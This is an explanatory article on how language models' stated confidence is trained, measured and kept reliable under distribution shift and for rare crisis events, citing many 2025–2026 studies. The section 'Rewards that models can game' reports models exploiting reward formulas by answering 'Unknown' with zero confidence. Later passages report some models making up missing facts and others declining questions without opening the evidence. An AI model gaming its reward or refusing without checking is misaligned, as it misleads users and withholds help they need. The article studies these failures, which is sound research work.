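The average reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p, its chance of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, saying 60% earns 0.36 on average, while saying 100% earns 0.20. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

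Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and assigning it 0% confidence. With the squared error alone, the best average reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct, and this is zero when p is 0 as well as when p is 1.

Unlike the exams that Kalai and colleagues propose, this reward never favors abstaining, because an answer with an honestly reported probability p of being correct earns p² on average, while giving up earns 0. The model gives its best answer with a probability attached, and the user decides whether that probability is high enough to act on. This seems better for an emergency adviser, because the people in charge usually know more than the model about how much harm a mistake would do. One weakness is that the squared penalty is nearly the same whether the model reports a 1% risk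 or a 0.1% risk.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the two proposals are closely related. If someone picks the exam's threshold t at random, with the chance of each threshold proportional to 1 − t, low thresholds are likelier than high ones. If the model then answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t, a right answer earns 2q − q² on average and a wrong one loses q². These are exactly the rewards Damani and colleagues use.

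### How well it works

Damani and colleagues trained a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. These are the results on new questions of the same kind:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
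|---|---|---|---|
| None after pre-training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that rates confidence | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The model that learned from correctness alone also had a Brier score of 0.37. A model would get exactly these scores if it answered 63% of the questions correctly and always said it was 100% sure. On these questions, training still lowered the trained model's ECE, because its accuracy rose by 23 points, but apparently eliminated what little discrimination it had. The common claim that this kind of training harms calibration therefore needs some qualification.

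Asking the model to think about its uncertainty improved calibration much less than changing the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with the same reward in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model was still wrong about two-thirds of the time, but it was more than 70% confident in only 4% of its wrong answers, down from 89% before training.

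### Rewards that models can game

The balance between correctness and confidence matters a great deal. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model using different rewards and measured its accuracy on questions like those above, sorted by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63% | 42% | 20% |
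| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward formulas predict these failures. Doubling the squared error makes the best average reward p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. A wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of zero, so a model that expects to be right less than half the time does better by giving one. With the logarithmic score, this strategy gets a higher reward whenever p is below about 65%. Some of the trained models did this, answering "Unknown" and stating a confidence of zero.

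The developer never chose the 50% or 65% threshold for answering, which was an accidental result of the formula. A user might welcome "Unknown" from a model with a 30% chance of being right, but in an emergency, an answer with a 30% chance of identifying the right poison could be well worth hearing.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, but still give the best average score for reporting the true probability. In theory, any of these rewards should teach a model to report that probability. Training is imperfect, though, and the models mostly erred in the direction with the smaller penalty. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. A crisis adviser trained to err towards caution would distort its probabilities with a judgment about stakes, like the engineer who reports 20% as 60% because lives are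 at risk.

Guo and colleagues tried a simpler signal. They trained a model to write a warning marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. The model therefore scores higher on average by using the marker when its chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a warning rose from 38% to 59%. Because the warning appears during the reasoning, someone can look up the missing fact before the model answers.

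### Confidence that stays bunched

A model can have low average calibration error while using only a few confidence levels. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open reasoning models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers to a set of maths problems. They then trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward from Damani and colleagues, but its confidence stayed bunched around a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

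The American internists made a similar error, as their confidence barely fell on cases that almost all of them got wrong. This kind of error is especially harmful in a crisis, when questions are likely to be harder than usual and people need the model's confidence to fall accordingly.

The cause seems to be that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does. The model produces several answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the model almost never says 40%, it almost never finds out that 40% would have earned more. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards each confidence value is

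(how often the model states it) × (its average reward − the overall average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model gives a confidence of 95% in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 40% in the remaining case. A confidence of 40% scores about 0.30 more than the model's average, but training reinforces it in proportion to how often the model gives it, so the push towards it is only 0.001 × 0.30, or 0.0003. If the model gave 40% one time in five, the push would be about 160 times stronger.

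To fix this, they widen the model's range of confidence before reinforcement learning begins. They have the model answer each question 50 times and use its success rate to set a target confidence for each answer. The target is halfway between the success rate and 100% for a right answer, and halfway between the success rate and 0% for a wrong one. If the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones a target of 20%, so the average over all 50 is still 40%. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learns the confidence figures from all the answers but learns the reasoning only from the right ones.

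Wang and colleagues tested this preparation with five confidence-training methods. Besides the reward from Damani and colleagues, these included ReDoubt, which trains confidence separately after the model has learned to solve problems, and DCPO, which penalises the gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. These are averages over eight sets of maths problems:

| Method | ECE | ECE with preparation | AUROC | AUROC with preparation |
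|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 0.32 | not tested | 0.73 | not tested |
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| DCPO | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The other two methods also improved, and accuracy didn't fall. With the reward from Damani and colleagues, the correlation between a model's average confidence and its accuracy on a problem set rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

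The table also suggests that bunched confidence figures can still be useful. Even without the preparation, the squared-error reward gave an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model. A model that only ever gives 90% or 95% can still rank its answers quite well if those it gives 95% are right more often. A user could then correct the figures, but only with records of similar past cases.

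### An accuracy signal inside the model

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that a model's stated confidence is poor because the model has information about its own chances of being right but doesn't use it when it states a number.

As a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Miao and Ungar recorded these just before the model began to answer, and measured its success rate on each question by having it answer fifty times. They then fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the success rate. In one pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual success, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

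A second probe could predict the confidence the model would state. If the model based its stated confidence on the accuracy signal, the two probes should use similar weights, but their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed below 0.04. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the two signals were about as unrelated as chance would make them.

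Miao and Ungar also report that the relationship reversed when a single prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. They attribute the reversal to the reasoning interfering with the rating. But their prompt asked for the rating first, so the model's written reasoning can't have affected it, though something else about the combined request may have.

To connect the signals, they changed the model's activations directly, which researchers call steering. They took the difference between its activations when it stated high and low confidence on the same question, and added a multiple of that difference while the model produced its rating. In a Llama model, this could lower average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% to 18% or raise it to 86%. They then used the accuracy probe to choose how much to steer on each question.

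| Model | ECE without steering | ECE with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.36 | 0.11 |

These are large improvements, but steering mostly makes the model repeat the probe's estimate. Anyone with access to the activations could skip the steering and read the probe directly. The result is better evidence that the model contains useful information than that steering is a practical way to extract it.

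It's less clear what the signal represents. A probe that reads the activations before the model answers may only be detecting how hard a question looks. That would fit Moran and Whiting's finding that models judge general difficulty better than their own ability. The signal can also be hard to read. A linear probe that Damani and colleagues fitted to the last layer of their correctness-only model had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.69 for the stated confidence of the model they had trained on the combined reward. Miao and Ungar used earlier layers and different questions, which could account for some of the difference between the two studies.

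Post-training doesn't seem to destroy a model's mechanism for stating confidence. Steering directions taken from pretrained models also worked on their post-trained versions, cutting one Llama assistant's average confidence from 88% to 11%. This doesn't show that the accuracy signal also survives.

Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that training can link a model's stated confidence to its internal information about whether an answer is right. Before their confidence training, the activations behind right and wrong answers both led to high stated confidence. Afterwards, the last layers produced low stated confidence for many wrong answers, while the model's other activations changed little. This looks more like training a model to use information it already had than teaching it something new about its abilities.

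All these experiments used models far smaller than the best current ones, and Claude Sonnet 5's results on trivia show that a post-trained model can state its confidence well. The repairs, whether rewarding a model or fitting a probe, also need thousands of questions with known answers. No such set exists for a new kind of crisis, so a model would have to rely on what it learned from trivia and maths.

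## Does a model's confidence stay reliable on unfamiliar cases?

A model's confidence usually becomes less reliable on unfamiliar cases, and you can't tell how much less from its results on familiar ones. In 2026 tests, models that were almost perfectly calibrated on one kind of question stayed that way on some new kinds but became extremely overconfident on others.

Suppose an app identifies mushrooms from photographs. Its developers tested it in Sweden, where the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. A tourist opens it in Japan, where some poisonous species look like edible Swedish ones. The app matches each photo to the most similar species it was trained to recognize and still reports 75% confidence, but those answers are now right half the time. This change in the mushrooms, with the app itself unchanged, is an example of distribution shift.

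### Why a correction stops working

The app's 75% may itself be a correction. Developers often find that a model's raw probabilities are too high, and the standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a number T before turning them into probabilities. With two possible answers, a raw probability p becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

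Mandel and Barnes used the same formula, with a in place of 1/T, to make the Canadian analysts' forecasts more extreme. A T above 1 makes forecasts less extreme. With T = 2, a raw 90% becomes 75%, which is right for Sweden but 25 points too high for Japan. On an easy set of mushrooms, where the raw 90% was already accurate, the correction makes the app 15 points underconfident.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) showed that image classifiers' confidence becomes less reliable on unfamiliar pictures. They distorted test pictures in sixteen ways, at five strengths. With temperature scaling, the expected calibration error (ECE) was low for slight distortions but rose considerably as the distortion got worse. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave better calibration under distortion. When they gave networks trained to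 read digits pictures that weren't digits, most of the methods still produced confident answers.

Language models have the same problem. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They chose the temperature T using either similar questions or a general collection of instructions and answers.

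| ECE | No correction | T from similar questions | T from different material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The correction left two of the four models worse calibrated than no correction when it used the wrong material. Jin and colleagues propose training the model itself to spread its probabilities more evenly. This reduced expected calibration error on the unfamiliar questions to between 0.04 and 0.11, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. The method also assumes that the model is overconfident before this training.

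*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps explain why a correction that looked perfect can still fail. A model gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80% right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But all its errors come from one kind of problem, in which it confuses minutes with hours, and anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every mistake.

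If the minutes-and-hours problems grow from 20% of the test to 60%, accuracy falls to 40% while confidence stays at 80%. The model is no worse at any single question than it was before. It looked calibrated earlier because the problems it gets wrong happened to make up a fifth of the test.

### From maths to trivia

Training a model to state its confidence might carry over better than adjusting its probabilities afterwards. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. They rewarded the first figure for matching the model's success rate over several attempts, and the second for matching whether that particular answer was right. All the training questions were maths problems. These are the results for the second figure in a model with 30 billion parameters:

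| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, like the training questions | 82% | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Graduate-level science | 58% | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Trivia | 57% | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA, very hard factual questions | 5% | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The type of question affected calibration and discrimination differently. The model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely on trivia than on maths, but on trivia it separated right answers from wrong ones better. In a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the science questions harmed discrimination (AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.59) more than calibration (ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09).

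The 30-billion-parameter model became less confident on the hardest questions. An ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence must have been close to 82% on maths and at most 45% on SimpleQA. That is a big drop, but accuracy fell by 77 points. A version trained only to be correct had an ECE of 0.94 on SimpleQA, which means it gave wrong answers with near certainty almost every time.

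One method Finlay and colleagues used for comparison asks for the model's confidence only before it reasons. On maths, its ECE was 0.02 and its AUROC was 0.51. Its ECE was 0.19 on science, 0.18 on trivia and 0.76 on SimpleQA. Each ECE is almost exactly the gap between the model's accuracy and 80%, so the model apparently gave a confidence of about 80% whatever the question. The ECE was low on maths because the model got 83% of those questions right.

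Good calibration on familiar cases also doesn't show which method will stay calibrated on unfamiliar ones. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two confidence figures, the smaller model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly on maths, from 0.028 to 0.024, but rose on SimpleQA from 0.30 to 0.53.

### Corrections that need no answer key

In the first week of a crisis, there may be plenty of questions to ask a model, but nobody has an answer key. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) try to calibrate a model's confidence from the questions alone. They ask the model each question twice, record whether the two answers match, and fit a curve that converts a confidence score into the expected rate of agreement. The score can be the model's token probability or a prediction of agreement learned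 from its internal activations. They tested the method on nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| ECE | Maths, same set | Maths, other set | Factual questions, same set | Factual questions, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Corrected token probability | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Learned score, corrected | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

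Correcting the token probabilities more than halved the error on familiar maths problems but increased it on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar factual questions, the correction still helped, but much less than on familiar ones. It did not improve discrimination, which stayed at an AUROC of about 0.65 on the familiar questions, while the learned score reached 0.69. Zollo and colleagues prove that their method becomes calibrated to the rate of agreement as the number of questions grows, but the proof assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones.

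Dey and colleagues refit the correction to a model's confidence scores using 500 questions of the new kind, without known answers, and a separate predictor of correctness. Across changes of difficulty, task and subject, this lowered two small models' average squared error by 5% to 16%, compared with a correction fitted to familiar questions with known answers. Squared error depends on both calibration and discrimination, but both corrections keep the scores in the same order apart from ties, so most of the gain is probably in calibration.

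Better probabilities didn't always lead to better decisions. In one test on harder maths problems, any answer with less than 90% confidence went to a human reviewer. Refitting the correction lowered one model's highest confidence from just above 90% to 89.95%, so the share of answers that skipped review fell from 73% to zero.

All these shifts are mild compared with the shift a crisis would bring. The models' confidence had not been trained or corrected on trivia questions, but their pre-training had covered the subjects of those questions extensively. With a new virus, a model would lack both practice at stating its confidence and the knowledge to answer. The test questions also have settled answers. The models tested are much smaller than the best current ones, which might do better.

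### Wars outside the news

Some crises are unfamiliar to models because few people write about them in English. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) counted English-language news articles per violent or protest event in 22 countries between 2020 and 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9. Nemkova then gave two models only the name of a country and the dates of a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths in armed conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level in that period.

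The test used 660 cases, 132 of them escalations. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a forecaster's alarms that were right with the share of escalations it caught. The logistic regression is a simple statistical formula that predicts escalation from recent violence and doesn't include the country's identity as an input.

| F1 score | Neglected countries | Middle group | Heavily covered countries | All |
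|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven neglected countries. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the heavily covered countries, so it missed all five that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into violent and peaceful ones instead of forecasting.

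That seems a fair description of how they behaved here, but the comparison with the formula needs care. The formula did best overall but only tied with Llama in the neglected countries. Even there the formula had little skill, since the published rates imply that it raised an alarm in 64% of the cases that escalated and 53% of those that didn't. It also used death counts from the 30 days before each forecast, while the models were given nothing recent. An expert given only "Myanmar, March" could do little more than recall what Myanmar is usually like.

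In a second test, Nemkova gave the models some evidence, and they did worse. Llama's overall score fell from 0.37 to 0.25 and GPT-4o's from 0.33 to 0.17. But this evidence was three monthly counts of events, older and more limited than the data the formula used. The models might still do well with the formula's data.

The study recorded only yes-or-no answers, not confidence, so it can't show whether the models were calibrated. Escalation followed in 25% of the neglected cases. Llama was about 75 points overconfident if its "yes" meant near certainty, but perfectly calibrated if it would have given a probability of 25% each time. In the second case, its estimates still wouldn't have distinguished the cases that escalated from those that didn't. Warning every time would be the right policy for an aid agency that considers a missed escalation more than three times as harmful as a false alarm.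 Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Questions that can't be answered

Sometimes the right response to an unfamiliar case is to decline to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* to test whether models do this, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from twenty datasets. One is about how much prednisone to give a dog whose vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but it doesn't include the dog's weight. Others have a false premise, have no known answer, or concern events after the model's training.

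The twenty models abstained nearly perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Making models larger hardly helped. Training them to reason made abstention worse, reducing it by 24% on average in two models compared with their original versions. Those models often made up the missing information, and gave a definite answer even when their reasoning included doubts. Longer reasoning improved their accuracy on answerable problems but generally reduced abstention further.

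Rewarding models for correct answers probably makes them abstain less, because it encourages guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of models after each stage of post-training and found that the stage that used this reward reduced abstention.

Later work mostly agrees that more reasoning doesn't make models more likely to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, so the effort went into looking for answers that didn't exist. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on instructions for a robot. The models declined 41% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the picture, but only 3% of the time when the instruction could have meant more than one object. Higher reasoning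 settings lowered abstention across the GPT-5.4 family.

The newest models can do much better when declining is one of the listed answers. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models about four decades of satellite images and let them answer "insufficient evidence". Each model had three attempts at twelve questions where that was the correct answer. Ten models each chose it in at least 30 of their 36 attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash chose it in five.

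Some models now give up too easily, and an adviser that says it doesn't know without looking at the evidence is of little use in an emergency. GPT-6 Astra declined 39% of the questions that required it to recognise something in the images, usually after two or three steps and mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions on every attempt, and Opus 5.5 got 12 of those 25 right every time.

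In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) separated caution from real sensitivity. They gave eight recent models 194 specialist questions about the Arctic, each with four possible answers and the option to abstain. Then they replaced the right answer with another wrong one and asked again.

| Share of responses that abstained | Right answer listed | Right answer removed |
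|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 2% |

On average, removing the right answer raised abstention by only five points. Wilcox and colleagues count it as an error when a model abstains and the right answer is listed. This seems harsh, because a model that doesn't know the answer should say so. Astra chose well which questions to answer. The published rates imply that, when the right answer was listed, Astra was correct on roughly nine in ten of the questions it answered, while 5.6 Sol answered almost every question and was correct on fewer than six in ten.

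Yet Astra picked an answer 26% of the time when every option was wrong. Recognizing that one doesn't know the answer is evidently easier than noticing that every option is wrong, and a crisis may require the latter. For example, doctors choosing among four known diseases need to be told if the patient has none of them. However, no Arctic expert checked the questions, so some options counted as wrong may be right.

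### Noticing that a case is unfamiliar

A system can lower its confidence on an unfamiliar case only if it can detect that the case is unfamiliar. Astra's well-chosen abstentions and the fall in confidence on SimpleQA are decent evidence that models have some of this information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds to this evidence. It reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but still answer the unsolvable ones. This resembles the accuracy signal that Miao and Ungar found. If models do have this information, better training could teach them to use it.

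But confidence on unfamiliar cases is sometimes uninformative or misleading. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tuned a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to choose from lists of options. On familiar tasks it was right 79% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. When it had to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, accuracy fell to 19% but ECE rose only to 0.11, so its average confidence must have dropped to 30% or less. Some of that drop may have come simply from spreading probability over so many options. On these messages and on a set of financial news posts, even the 5% of answers it was most confident in were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

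Saeed and colleagues also measured unfamiliarity directly, as the distance between a new input's activations and those of familiar inputs. This distance was almost useless for predicting errors, with AUROCs of 0.54 for the small model and 0.50 for a larger one. Some strange-looking inputs were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some questions that looked just like familiar ones. The Japanese mushroom posed the same problem as those questions, and even a model that judged unfamiliarity perfectly by appearance would miss such cases. The doctors in the endocrinology study made similar errors when they worked outside their specialty.

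A change is easier to detect across many cases than in one. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of answers a model gave in its latest fifty cases with its usual mix. This caught 95% to 99% of the shifts in how common each answer was, which measures based on confidence or distance had missed. A hospital could use this method in an epidemic, when fifty patients may arrive within days, although it wouldn't reveal which diagnoses were wrong. It wouldn't help a government judge whether its neighbour is about to invade, because the government has only one case.

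## Can calibration be shown for events that almost never happen?

A government wondering whether its neighbour will invade can't score a forecaster on that one case. A couple of surprises can be enough to show that a forecaster understates risks of around 1 in 1,000, but showing that she is well calibrated takes thousands of comparable cases, which real crises don't provide. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as simulated disasters and near-misses, each of which depends on an assumption that may not hold in a real crisis.

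### Three thousand quiet trials

Suppose an engineer says that dams of a certain type have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year. If the true chance is p and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n dam-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred dam-years without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3% a year. Supporting the engineer's claim takes about 3,000 dam-years without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

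Refuting her is much easier. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more failures in the first hundred dam-years would be only about 1 in 200.

The trials also have to be independent, so a thousand dams on the same river aren't a thousand trials if one flood could destroy them all. Historical data is even more limited. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If each of those 81 years was an independent trial with the same risk, the record rules out yearly risks above about 4%. But 81 years without nuclear use in war are only about five times as likely with a yearly risk of 0.02% as with a risk of 2%, which is a hundred times higher.

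A model could instead make 3,000 forecasts of 0.1% about unrelated events. That would test whether its 0.1% forecasts are calibrated in general, but its forecast about nuclear war could still be wrong.

### Twenty cases in ten thousand

Not every crisis judgment involves a tiny probability. Suppose a model answers 10,000 medical questions, all with 95% confidence, and twenty of them concern a crisis. It is right 95% of the time on the ordinary questions but only half the time on the crisis questions. That 45-point gap adds at most

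(20 / 10,000) × 0.45 = 0.0009

to its expected calibration error (ECE). Luck alone would typically move its accuracy on 10,000 questions by about 0.002, so nobody would notice. If the model were right on 95.09% of the ordinary questions, its ECE would be zero.

Scoring the twenty cases separately would reveal the problem. If the model's 95% confidence were accurate, it would get ten or more of them wrong less than one time in ten million. So a few cases can be enough to test confidence in rare situations, as long as the claims aren't about tiny probabilities.

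Cases for testing calibration on rare events have to be chosen by what people knew beforehand, regardless of whether the event then happened. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that scoring forecasters only on the extreme events that happened rewards exaggeration. For example, someone who predicts a flood every day would appear highly accurate if only the days with floods were checked.

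Weather researchers have a better test, called tail calibration. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) explains that forecasts that are well calibrated overall can still be badly calibrated for extremes. The test compares how many extreme events occurred with how many the forecasts implied, and checks whether the forecasts got the severity of those events right.

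Average Brier scores also hide skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the others gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10.

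### A guarantee about the average

Conformal prediction seems to avoid this problem because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability, and the set contains the right answer at least, say, 95% of the time.

1. Take n past cases with known answers, and score how badly the model's output fitted the right answer in each.
2. Rank the scores from best to worst, and find the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
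3. In a new case, list every answer whose score is no worse than that one.

The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its right answer is on the list at least 95% of the time. This holds even for a bad model, which produces longer lists.

But the 95% coverage is an average over all cases. In 10,000 cases, the method can miss 500 and still reach 95%. Those misses could include all twenty crisis cases if it covered 95.2% of the others.

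A hospital could apply the method to its crisis cases alone. With twenty past crises, the position in step 2 is 0.95 × 21, which rounds up to 20, so the cutoff is the worst of the twenty scores. With fewer than nineteen crises, the method has to list every possible answer. A 99.9% guarantee would require at least 999 past crises. The guarantee also holds only if the next crisis is exchangeable with the earlier ones, so it would not cover a new kind of crisis.

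### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. If missing the disaster would be 200 times as harmful as a false alarm, people should act whenever the chance is above about 0.5%, so relying on her forecast would lead them not to act when they should.

The Brier score barely registers it. Her expected penalty, beyond what an accurate forecast would get, is (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, treats the mistake as more serious:

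0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014.

| True chance | Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 61% | 60% | 0.00010 | 0.0002 |

Forecasting a 0.1% chance of disaster when the true chance is 1% is a smaller error under the Brier score than forecasting 60% when the true chance is 61%. The logarithmic score makes the first error nearly seventy times as large as the second.

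Damani and colleagues train on the Brier score with answers to questions, and *AlphaBet* (2026) does so with forecasts of events. The score is proper, so the true probability earns the best average reward, but a model gains more from a tiny improvement on ordinary questions than from learning to tell 1% from 0.1%. A developer who trains a crisis adviser this way shouldn't assume that its very low probabilities are precise.

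The logarithmic score gives rare events more weight than the Brier score does, but it can't make up for a lack of data. When a disaster's true chance is 1%, it doesn't happen in about 99 of 100 cases, and in each of those a forecaster who said 0.1% gets a better score under both rules than one who said 1%. The accurate forecaster's average lead reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 2,000 such questions with the Brier score and about 1,100 with the logarithmic score.

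The logarithmic penalty is also infinite when something happens that the forecaster called impossible. Developers can avoid this by scoring every probability below some floor, such as 0.1%, as if it equalled the floor. *AlphaBet* shows that this makes the score no longer proper. With a floor of 0.1%, a model gets its best expected score by reporting zero for any event whose chance is below about 0.27%, a range that includes many of the risks a crisis adviser should report.

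The logarithmic score's other drawback is that it can reward a model for deliberately giving a wrong answer. This shouldn't matter when the model is forecasting whether a particular dam will fail this year, because it can't choose a different event to forecast.

### What forecasting benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks test models on real future events, using questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Two of these benchmarks, from late 2025, seem at first to contradict each other.

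*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench and tested five models on 300 questions. All five were overconfident, with average confidence between 74% and 82% but accuracy between 64% and 69%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used Prophet Arena, a benchmark of 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports. The five models it highlights had expected calibration errors between 0.041 and 0.067, all lower than the market's 0.069.

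Much of the disagreement comes from how much information the tests gave the models. Nel gave them only the question and the rules for settling it. Prophet Arena also gave them recent news and current market prices. A model that just repeated the market price would have been as well calibrated as the market. GPT-5's Brier score of 0.184 was almost the same as the market's 0.187.

KalshiBench also exaggerates some of the miscalibration. It reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, treating each stated number as the chance of "yes". But GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50% only once, so it was evidently stating its confidence in its own answer. Comparing its average confidence of 80% with its accuracy of 65% is fairer, and still shows that it was overconfident by 15 points. Claude Opus 4.5 was overconfident by less than five points. Its ECE was 0.12, but with 300 questions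 in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically get about 0.06 by chance.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) scored six models on 3,000 settled questions, again without news or prices. On questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the average rate would have scored 0.216, so the models had some predictive skill, but not much. Three of the four had training data that ran past that date, so they may have seen some of the answers. Newer versions did no better than older ones. Geopolitics, the category closest to a crisis, had only 34 questions, on which two versions of Claude Opus scored 0.10 and 0.23.

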